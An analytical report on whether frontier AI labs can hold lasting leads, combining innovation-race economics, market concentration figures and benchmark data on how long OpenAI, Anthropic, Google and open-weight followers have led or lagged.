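A lab pays to train a model once, however many customers use it. A $5 billion training run takes up a tenth of revenue at a lab that brings in $50 billion, but all of it at a lab that brings in $5 billion. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this a classic case of economies of scale. They add that the same model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, so its cost is spread across industries as well as customers.

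When the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market, fewer labs can afford it. Suppose all the labs together have $100 billion a year left after the direct cost of serving customers, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five labs. If the cost triples while the $100 billion only doubles, the market can support three. Spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled each year up to 2024, and Korinek and Vipra thought this was increasingly pushing the market toward natural monopoly, where there is room for only one supplier. They thought it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster after that.

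Revenue can also widen a gap. The lab with the best model attracts customers and spends their money on chips for the next model. Researchers tend to go to the labs with the most chips because they want to train the largest models.

A lab also learns from use, since customers' corrections and complaints show where a model fails. MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, an investor newsletter whose author owns stocks, names data as the likely source of a long-term advantage for Anthropic and OpenAI. It notes that Meta was practically giving away a coding model to customers who agreed to share their data. Korinek and Vipra, however, don't consider user data the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can even favor the laggard if each new batch adds much less than the last. They give more weight to the possibility that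 a lab will use its best model to speed up its own research.

### What narrows it

Knowledge also leaks from the leader to everyone else. Before ChatGPT, most labs published how they had designed their models. Competition has since ended that practice, which makes catching up harder, but researchers still take what they know with them when they change employers. Newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire from the leaders, which gets them experience that would otherwise take years to build.

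Distillation is harder to stop, because the follower learns from answers that the leader sells. The leader can forbid this and block suspicious accounts, but it can't hide the answers from paying customers. Distillation helps most when the follower is well behind, since imitating another model gives no obvious way to surpass it.

Training a model of a given quality also becomes cheaper every year, as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) emphasizes the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that matched an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, using published techniques. Estimates of training cost usually leave out the experiments before the final run, so the true saving may have been smaller. Cheaper training also doesn't necessarily let rivals catch up, since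 the leader can use the same savings to build a better model.

### A simple model of the gap

Suppose the leader is some number of points ahead of a follower on a scale of capability. Each quarter, self-reinforcement widens the gap by a fraction a, and diffusion, the spread of capability to others, narrows it by a fraction d. Then

next quarter's gap = this quarter's gap × (1 + a − d).

An 8-point gap shrinks by 20% a quarter if a = 0.10 and d = 0.30, leaving 3.3 points after a year. If a is 0.35 instead, the gap grows by 5% a quarter, to 9.7 points after a year. The follower copies equally fast in both cases, so rapid copying alone doesn't show that a lead will disappear.

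A lead can also last when d is larger than a, but only while the leader keeps making discoveries of its own. If these add 1 point to the gap each quarter in the first example, the gap shrinks from 8 points and levels off at 5, where the 20% lost to diffusion equals the 1 point gained.

The values of a and d can differ between followers. Google has the chips and staff to copy a rival quickly, but a small startup may not. The gaps among the leading labs could therefore keep closing while the gap between them and everyone else grows, which would make the top-tier claim true and the single-leader claim false.

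*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which gaps between AI developers close completely. In its model, developers divide their investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many head-to-head comparisons as they can. The gaps disappear if extra investment eventually yields almost nothing and if developers keep improving most where they are furthest behind. The second condition fails if a developer is far behind but can no longer improve much, which could happen to a lab that runs out of money for chips.

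They then looked at ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When a developer's gap to its best rival in some skill was 10 points larger, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more. The calculation allows each developer its own normal rate of improvement in each skill, so this result could reflect labs recovering quickly from an unusually bad quarter and returning to their usual places behind the leader, rather than very fast diffusion.

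The raw gaps are easier to compare with the simple model. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance from the first-ranked model to the 10th fell by 53%, or about 8% a quarter, and the distance to the 50th fell by 66%, or about 12% a quarter. These rates don't measure d − a for any one follower, because different companies held 10th place at different times and one company can hold several places at once.

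### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

People often measure a lead in months, but a lead that stays constant in months can still grow in capability. If the frontier rises 1 point a month, a follower with an eight-month lag is 8 points behind. If the frontier speeds up to 2 points a month and the lag stays at eight months, the gap grows to 16 points.

This complicates the second example above. If the pace of progress increases by 5% every quarter, the gap in points between the leader and a follower with a constant time lag will also grow by 5% every quarter, from 8 points to 9.7 in a year. The leader would seem to be pulling away even though the follower was no further behind in time.

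Both measures affect a company's profits. With an eight-month lag, the leader has each new capability to itself for eight months, whether progress is fast or slow. With faster progress, it has more exclusive capabilities to sell at any one time. The extra profit from leading may therefore rise even though rivals match each advance as quickly as before.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how governments might verify limits on AI development, distinguishes the calendar lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. Suppose the follower in the faster race, 16 points behind, gets half its progress from the leader's ideas and would gain only 1 point a month without them. If the leader stopped and no new ideas arrived, the follower would need 16 months to catch up, twice the calendar lag. The catch-up time is more useful for a lab that may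 have to cut its spending.

### Who tries harder, the leader or the challenger?

In the simple model, a gap can shrink to almost nothing, but the follower never overtakes the leader. The model also leaves out each company's decision about how much to spend. Economists who study innovation races start from that decision, and two well-known results support opposite conclusions about whether a lead lasts.

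In a hypothetical market, an incumbent earns 40 a year from its current product, and both it and a challenger are trying to invent a better one. Their yearly profits depend on who succeeds and on whether anyone still buys the old product afterward.

| Outcome | Incumbent's profit | Challenger's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds | 40 | 0 |
| Incumbent succeeds | 100 | 0 |
| Challenger succeeds, old product still sells | 20 | 50 |
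| Challenger succeeds, old product is obsolete | 0 | 100 |

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the incumbent will win such a race. They assumed that invention is certain and goes to whoever spends more. For example, if the old product would still sell, the incumbent might earn 100 by winning and 20 by losing, so it has 80 at stake. The challenger might have only 50 at stake, because it would share the market and competition would lower prices. The incumbent therefore outspends the challenger and remains a monopoly.

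*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) reached the opposite conclusion by treating invention as uncertain. The incumbent keeps earning its 40 a year until someone succeeds, which may take a long time. If the new product would make the old one obsolete, success raises the incumbent's profit by 60 and the challenger's by 100, so the challenger tries harder and wins more often than not. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of what an incumbent gains from a new product only replaces profit it already had. The effect disappears when invention is certain, because the incumbent will then lose its old profit to the challenger if it doesn't act.

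Reinganum (1985) extended the argument to a series of inventions. Each winner enjoys a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger soon overthrows it.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, found that the original result also depends on the assumption that nobody can sell a patent. If owners can sell, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race, because it can sell the patent to the incumbent at a profit.

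*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) studies a continuing race between two companies. The gap between them tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profit, after the cost of their efforts. If two equal companies would fight each other on price, their combined profit is higher when one is far ahead, and the leader works harder to get there. But the paper also identifies cases in which the laggard works harder even though every other force favors the leader.

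Cabral (2000) argues in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* that a leader can pull away without working harder. A laggard that follows the leader's line of research will succeed or fail along with the leader, and so stay behind. To have a chance of overtaking, it has to try something different, even if that is slightly less promising, so on average it falls further back. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leading boat copies the other's course to protect its lead. He suspected that races with more than two competitors would be more complicated, which seriously limits how far the argument applies to AI, where more than two companies compete.

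Even a tiny head start can decide a race if the follower has no way to jump ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows this for a market in which two companies would both lose money if they raced to the end. The follower knows it will eventually have to give up, so it gives up at once. Competition returns if the research has several stages, because the follower may get lucky and finish one first, or if companies see each other's progress only after a delay. In these versions, companies compete hard while nearly even and drop out once they are far behind.

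### Which assumptions fit AI

Progress in AI is partly predictable. Scaling laws are measured relationships between the computing used in training and a model's performance, and a lab can use them to estimate what its spending will buy. This favors whoever can spend most, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. New training methods are much harder to predict, and they give a challenger the kind of chance Reinganum described.

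No AI lab holds a patent or other exclusive right that stops others from building an equally capable model, so winning one round doesn't shut rivals out. Gilbert (2006) surveys research on competition and innovation in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and explains that without exclusive rights, a company benefits from a cost-saving invention mainly through its own sales. Large companies therefore have more reason to invest, which is again an advantage of scale.

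The replacement effect is probably weak for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the profits from their existing models disappear quickly anyway. At the rate estimated in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a model version would lose about 94% of its market share in a year if rivals kept pace with the frontier. A lab that held back a better model to protect sales of its old one would soon lose those sales to rivals. Google has more to protect, because AI answers could reduce the profits of its search business.

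Budd and colleagues' argument gives some reason to expect leaders to pull away. In late 2024, when the best models were very similar, Korinek and Vipra noted that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running them. A clear leader could have charged much more. But models with similar overall scores aren't necessarily interchangeable. Raman and colleagues found that some developers keep particular strengths and weaknesses for years even as the gap between models narrows. These differences allow developers with similarly capable models to avoid the worst of a price war, which weakens the reason to expect one of them to pull ahead.

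AI development best fits the intermediate case described by Fudenberg and colleagues. It moves in stages, and labs keep most of their work secret until they release a model, so a close follower has a real chance of jumping ahead and good reason to keep spending. A distant follower has little chance and may give up. This suggests that a small group of labs will compete closely while others drop out, which supports the top-tier claim more than the single-leader claim, as long as the market is large enough to pay for several labs.

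### Studies of the AI market

Korinek and Vipra compared AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years until only one or a few remained, earning high profits. AI has the same large fixed costs and customers who are reluctant to change supplier. It mostly lacks network effects, since ChatGPT doesn't become more valuable to one person because others use it.

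Their own paper shows how quickly the market can change. The first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, though most of them still trailed the better models OpenAI had released by then.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration throughout the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of all companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. US authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

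| Part of the supply chain | Index | Number of equal companies with the same index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

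Model making looks very competitive by this measure, cloud computing is moderately concentrated, and chip production has near-monopolies. But the 490 figure seems to count every release equally, whether or not anyone pays for the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, attracts customers who like to switch. The market looks more concentrated by revenue. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* represents it as three developers with about 27% of paid revenue each, and these three alone would give an index of about 2,190.

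The bottlenecks in chip production affect all the labs, so they give a lab a lead only if it secures more than its share. They also affect profits. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of a product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Computing cost Anthropic about 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so a 10% increase in the price of computing would have cost it about another 5.5% of revenue.

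Grogan argues that models are becoming a commodity and that the lasting profits will go instead to companies with private data, systems built into customers' work, security clearances and a record of reliability. In his view a customer can replace one lab's model with another's "in an afternoon."

Anthropic's results since Grogan wrote this in March 2026 don't look like those of a commodity producer. Its revenue has grown rapidly, and its estimated gross margin is above 70%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a shortage of computing capacity may be holding prices up. Even if Grogan is right about where the value lies, he could be wrong about who gets it, because labs can also build products around their models, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

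*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily customers can switch, using an economic model with two periods. In the first, a developer sets a fee for its AI model and decides how much technical information to share. A second company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for its own users and learns to do this more cheaply. In the second period, a rival developer appears and the deployer can switch, but some of what it has learned applies only to the first developer's AI model.

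If the deployer learns little, the first developer charges a high fee in the first period and then lets the deployer leave. If the deployer learns a lot, the developer charges less at first, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and has more to lose by leaving. The developer then earns the money back in the second period. Low prices today could therefore mean either that models have become a commodity or that labs are charging less now to keep customers later.

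The quality of the underlying models never changes in this analysis, so it concerns profit without a lead. Xu and colleagues find that the first developer has more trouble keeping its customer when more of the deployer's experience is useful with other models. Software that sends each task to the cheapest adequate model has the same effect, because it makes customers plan for switching from the start.

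### Competing with one's own future products

A company with no rivals may still have trouble charging high prices, because its customers can wait. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in 1972 about goods that last. Suppose a company sells permanent software licenses, and some buyers would pay $100 and others only $40. Once the first group has bought at $100, the company will want to cut the price to $40 to reach the second. If the first group expects this soon, it won't pay $100. Coase concluded that when buyers know a seller can cut its price quickly, the price falls almost at once to the cost of production, which is now called the Coase conjecture.

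Charging by use may help AI labs avoid this problem, even though they keep replacing their products with better and cheaper ones. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4. But customers who pay by the token don't own anything afterward, so the lab can charge them again when they come back with new work the next day. Customers who wait for a cheaper model also go without a model's help in the meantime. Coase suggested renting as a way for a seller to avoid the problem, and billing by use is much like renting.

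The conjecture still applies to large jobs that a customer needs done only once, such as rewriting an old computer system. Suppose the job costs $1,000 now and will cost $300 in six months. If the finished system is worth $200 a month, waiting saves $700 but loses $1,200 in value, so the customer goes ahead. If it is worth only $50 a month, waiting loses just $300 and makes sense. A buyer may also delay signing a long fixed-price contract to get better terms later. The conjecture fits open-weight models most closely, because customers download them once and keep them.

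### What theory leaves open

One lab can stay ahead only if its lead reinforces itself faster than its advances spread to any rival, or if it keeps making discoveries faster than others can copy them. For a top tier of labs to last, its members need to meet one of these conditions only against labs outside the tier. A company can profit without either kind of lead if its customers' experience with its model is hard to transfer to another.

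Theory doesn't supply the values of a and d, and small differences in them have large effects over the periods investors care about. Over nine years, a gap of 8 points grows to about 46 if a is 0.05 larger than d, and shrinks to 1.3 if a is 0.05 smaller.

Measuring the gap for a year or two shows only the difference between a and d. A gap that shrinks by 20% a quarter could come from a = 0.10 and d = 0.30, or from a = 0.40 and d = 0.60. If the labs then stopped half of the diffusion, the gap would still shrink by 5% a quarter in the first case but would grow by 10% a quarter in the second.

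## Benchmark evidence on the gaps between the leading labs

Test scores since 2023 show how long past leads lasted. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. A single benchmark can't track a lead for long, because the best models usually get close to full marks within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

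### How the index works

The index predicts a model's score on each benchmark from the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope s that sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities and difficulties together rather than choosing the difficulties by hand. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they did take.

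Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It places every other model on that scale, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

The formula also shows why a saturated benchmark, where the best models score close to 100%, hides differences between them. For example, two hypothetical benchmarks might both have a slope of 0.2 but difficulties of 150 and 175.

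| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 1% |
| 160 | 88% | 5% |
| 170 | 98% | 27% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 73% |

The models at 170 and 180 look almost identical on the easier benchmark but very different on the harder one. Many well-known tests, like the easier benchmark, now barely separate the leading models. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

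Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests of AI models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that takes a long series of decisions to win. At the basic difficulty, the best models won more than 90% of their games. At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none.

### What the confidence intervals mean

Epoch AI publishes a range around each score because every model has taken a limited number of tests. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (range 158.4 to 170.3) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (range 158.2 to 169.2). The 0.3-point gap is far too small to show which model was more capable.

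Overlapping ranges don't always mean a tie. Even GPT-5, which Epoch AI sets at 150 by convention, has a range of 147.3 to 156.3. Part of the uncertainty therefore seems to be about the scale as a whole, and an error there would move many models up or down together, which could leave their order unchanged. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the index that handles this better by comparing models directly.

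Scores also change after a model's release, as Epoch AI adds benchmarks and recalculates the scale. When GPT-6 Astra first took the top place, it had 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, they had 169 and 166. A difference of about a point between two labs may disappear with the next update.

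### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and it stayed in first place for 352 days. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at 98 days. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead "changed hands 17 times". But that count includes every new model that took first place, even if it replaced one from the same company. Sorting Epoch AI's scores by release date identifies 16 of the 17 changes. In eight of them, one lab overtook another, and in the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model.

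| Lab in first place | Since | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
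| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | at least 187 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

The missing change may involve Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and which scored 0.3 points lower. If it were counted as the leader for a few hours, there would be ten changes between labs and seven within OpenAI.

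The seven-week figure is therefore misleading for valuing a company. From the end of GPT-4's lead to mid-June 2026, OpenAI was first about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%. OpenAI always regained first place within 84 days of losing it, and twice did so within about three weeks.

No lab has stayed first for a full year. If a lab could expect to be first 80% of the time forever, its lead would be worth eight years of extra profit at a 10% discount rate, compared with ten for a permanent leader. In seven of the eight cases where the lead passed from one lab to another, the new leader was less than 3 points ahead of the old one, and it is harder to estimate how much extra profit a lab can earn from such a small lead. The exception was o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

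OpenAI's record also depends partly on its "Pro" models, which use more computing for each answer. Without them, Anthropic would have been first for a week in April 2026 and again from June 9, and first place would have passed between labs 11 times instead of 8. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, would have shared first place with o3 for four weeks in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's share of the time in first place would fall only slightly, to 78%.

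### How long rivals took to catch up

A lab can stay in first place for months even if rivals copy each advance quickly, because it may release a better model while they match its last one. Time in first place therefore doesn't measure the lag between labs. The next table takes four OpenAI models that ranked first and counts the days until Anthropic and Google each released a model that scored at least as high.

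| OpenAI model | Score | Anthropic's lag | Google's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 352 days | 427 days |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 156 days | 98 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 182 days | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 days | 70 days |

Lags among the three labs have fallen from about a year to between two and six months. Small differences in score can change these figures a lot. For example, Anthropic came within 0.4 points of GPT-5 after 109 days but took another 73 days to pass it.

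OpenAI's lead in points has not declined steadily in the same way. At release, o1 was about 7.6 points ahead of the best model from any other company, GPT-5 was 2.9 ahead, and GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.0 ahead. Rivals took 98 days to close o1's lead, but Anthropic closed almost all of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead in 47 days.

The frontier now moves faster, which accounts for some of this. Epoch AI found that it has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by about 6. A 5-point gap is equal to a little over four months of progress at the faster rate, compared with ten months at the slower one.

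### The standings in late 2026

On October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The best models from the three labs were within 3 points of one another, a gap equal to less than three months of progress at the recent rate.

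That near-tie lasted less than three weeks. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That score was 5 points above the October leaders and higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, and Hong (2026) places both models at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

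SemiAnalysis built a different test, GDPx, from 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. They described Fable 5.2 as "smart but expensive" and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon as an impressive improvement, though still overrated.

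First place has probably moved between labs more often since June. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading lab from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, four more than in the June scores. Recalculated scores may explain part of the difference. If all four extra changes happened after mid-June, the lead moved to another lab about every five weeks, compared with every three and a half months before.

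Google's position has been much less steady than the October tie suggests. In mid-June its best score was 155.1, about 6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. That put Google much closer to Meta (154.6 with Muse Spark) and xAI (154.3 with Grok 4.20) than to OpenAI or Anthropic. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released publicly on October 13, brought it back near the front.

### Larger gaps on particular tasks

Labs with similar overall scores can be further apart in a particular skill. Epoch AI also calculates scores for separate fields, on the same scale as the general index. When GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, it set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, according to Lee. A software company would therefore have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

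In cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both had a field score of 171 in October, although some cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

The gap is wider in Slay the Spire. In the tests that Mantell and Stewart describe, only OpenAI's models won more than a few games at the highest difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models had been trained on a lot of information about it. But GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of its games at the highest difficulty of this year's sequel, which is somewhat easier.

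Long tasks can turn a small difference in skill into a large difference in results. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 12% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 82%. A lab that is slightly ahead may therefore briefly have the only model a customer can use for such jobs.

A specialized lead would support a high valuation only if it lasted through several generations of models. The clearest sign of such persistence is in software engineering, where Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak. OpenAI has shown this weakness in two successive Astra models, on different sets of tests. That fits the earlier finding by Raman and colleagues that some developers keep particular strengths and weaknesses for years.

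OpenAI's advantage at Slay the Spire seems less likely to last. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, so other labs may soon catch up at the highest difficulty too.

### A single leader or a stable group?

According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's chart could mean that GPT-4 was an unusually large advance that took rivals a long time to match, or that competition has become much fiercer since. The falling lags support the second explanation. But short stays in first place are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a lab that releases a new model every two months will keep replacing its own model at the top even if it has no rivals.

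The single-leader claim fits the evidence poorly in its strict form, since first place has moved between labs at least eight times. A looser form, in which one lab is usually first and quickly recovers when it isn't, described OpenAI well until mid-2026 but has fit less well since. Anthropic matched OpenAI in October and took a clear lead in early November, which is already a reason to doubt that OpenAI's 80% can be projected forward.

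The evidence gives more support to the claim that a top tier of companies has a lasting lead. Every identified leader since March 2023 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies have spent heavily to join them. But the boundary between this group and its followers is not very clear. Google fell back among the followers for part of 2026, and xAI would have shared first place if not for a single OpenAI "Pro" model. The same companies may have traded places for three years because of a lasting barrier, or because a few close calls went their way. How quickly companies outside the group catch up is better evidence of whether such a barrier exists than the order within the group.

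### What a point is worth

Epoch AI counts a lead from the day a lab releases a model, so its figures miss any lead a lab holds with unreleased models. The index also doesn't measure how much customers would pay for a higher score.

The points can be roughly converted to a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR, an independent evaluator, developed this measure. When the ECI launched, 5 extra points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, Fable 5.2 can handle tasks about twice as long as the October leaders could, and a 3-point lead means tasks about 50% longer.

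However, the sizes of these steps depend on the statistical model behind the index. *General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. It also objects that researchers design benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, so the tests aren't an independent measure.

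Models with higher scores don't yet meet every employer's standards. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 performed about equally well, and neither reliably met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Hong then tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which also fell short, even though Fable 5.2 scores 8 points higher than Fable 5.1 did in October.

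The value of a lead also depends on the customer's task and the price of the model. Kan and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. A company that only needs to sort routine emails may do as well with a model that scores 150 points as with one that scores 174. But if a chip designer's task is just too hard for a model that scores 169, the extra 5 points could be worth far more than the difference in price.

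## How quickly open-weight and Chinese models catch up

The companies trying to catch up with the top tier publish open-weight models, are based in China, or both. Epoch AI noted in a comparison of Chinese and American models that nearly all the leading Chinese ones are open-weight. But Meta and Amazon have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

Most estimates put developers of open-weight and Chinese models only three to eight months behind the frontier, which makes the top-tier claim harder to defend than if they were years behind. The estimates vary because researchers use different tests and define "behind" differently.

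### Looking back and looking forward

A follower's lag can be backward-looking, meaning the time since the frontier was at the level of the follower's best model today, or forward-looking, meaning the time until the follower matches today's best frontier model. The forward-looking lag matters more to an investor because it shows how long a new model will have no open-weight equal, but nobody knows it until the follower has caught up.

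The same release can give very different figures for the lag, depending on how it is measured. On April 20, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had clearly passed that score five months earlier, so the backward-looking lag was five months. But K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to beat GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out in August 2025. Counting from its release, GPT-5's lead over open-weight models lasted more than eight months.

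A backward-looking lag also grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. Moonshot published the weights of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with closed models on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's release. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

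A company's lag grows between releases, so the average over all days is longer than the average over release days. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days, and each one is 60 days behind when it appears. The company's lag then rises from 60 days at each release to 120 just before the next, and averages 90.

The lag also depends on which release date is counted. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro through its own service since October 23. Customers willing to use that service could have a model as good as Fable 5.1 after 52 days, while those who wanted to run it on their own computers had to wait 64.

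Neither kind of lag measures how far ahead the best closed model is now. On another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, two points above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, which may explain part of the increase, but Anthropic and OpenAI had also released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

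### How far behind followers have been

Raschka made the same calculation for several well-known open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
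| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

Five selected releases are too few to show a trend, but they do show that money doesn't guarantee a short lag. Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, is almost three months further behind than Moonshot. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources than the companies following them, yet their lead over open-weight models has stayed at about six months instead of growing.

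Interconnects suggests scaling laws may be the reason. If capability rises by a fixed amount each time a lab multiplies its computing power by ten, a lab with three times a follower's computing power is ahead by only about half that amount. A large advantage in spending then produces a fairly small advantage in capability.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of 3.5 months behind the frontier from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. From January to late May 2026, they were an average of four months behind, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The difference isn't evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

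Both averages understate the followers' lag, because Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. Suppose a closed model with 150 points takes the lead on January 1, a 155-point model replaces it on March 1, and an open-weight model with 149 points appears on May 1. Under a strict rule, the open-weight model is four months behind, because the frontier passed 149 on January 1. If 149 and 150 count as a tie, the lag is measured from March 1 and is only two months.

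With the strict rule, Epoch AI's average for 2026 rises from four months to six. The longer figure fits better with the 8-point gap, because the frontier takes almost seven months to rise 8 points at its recent pace of about 14 points a year.

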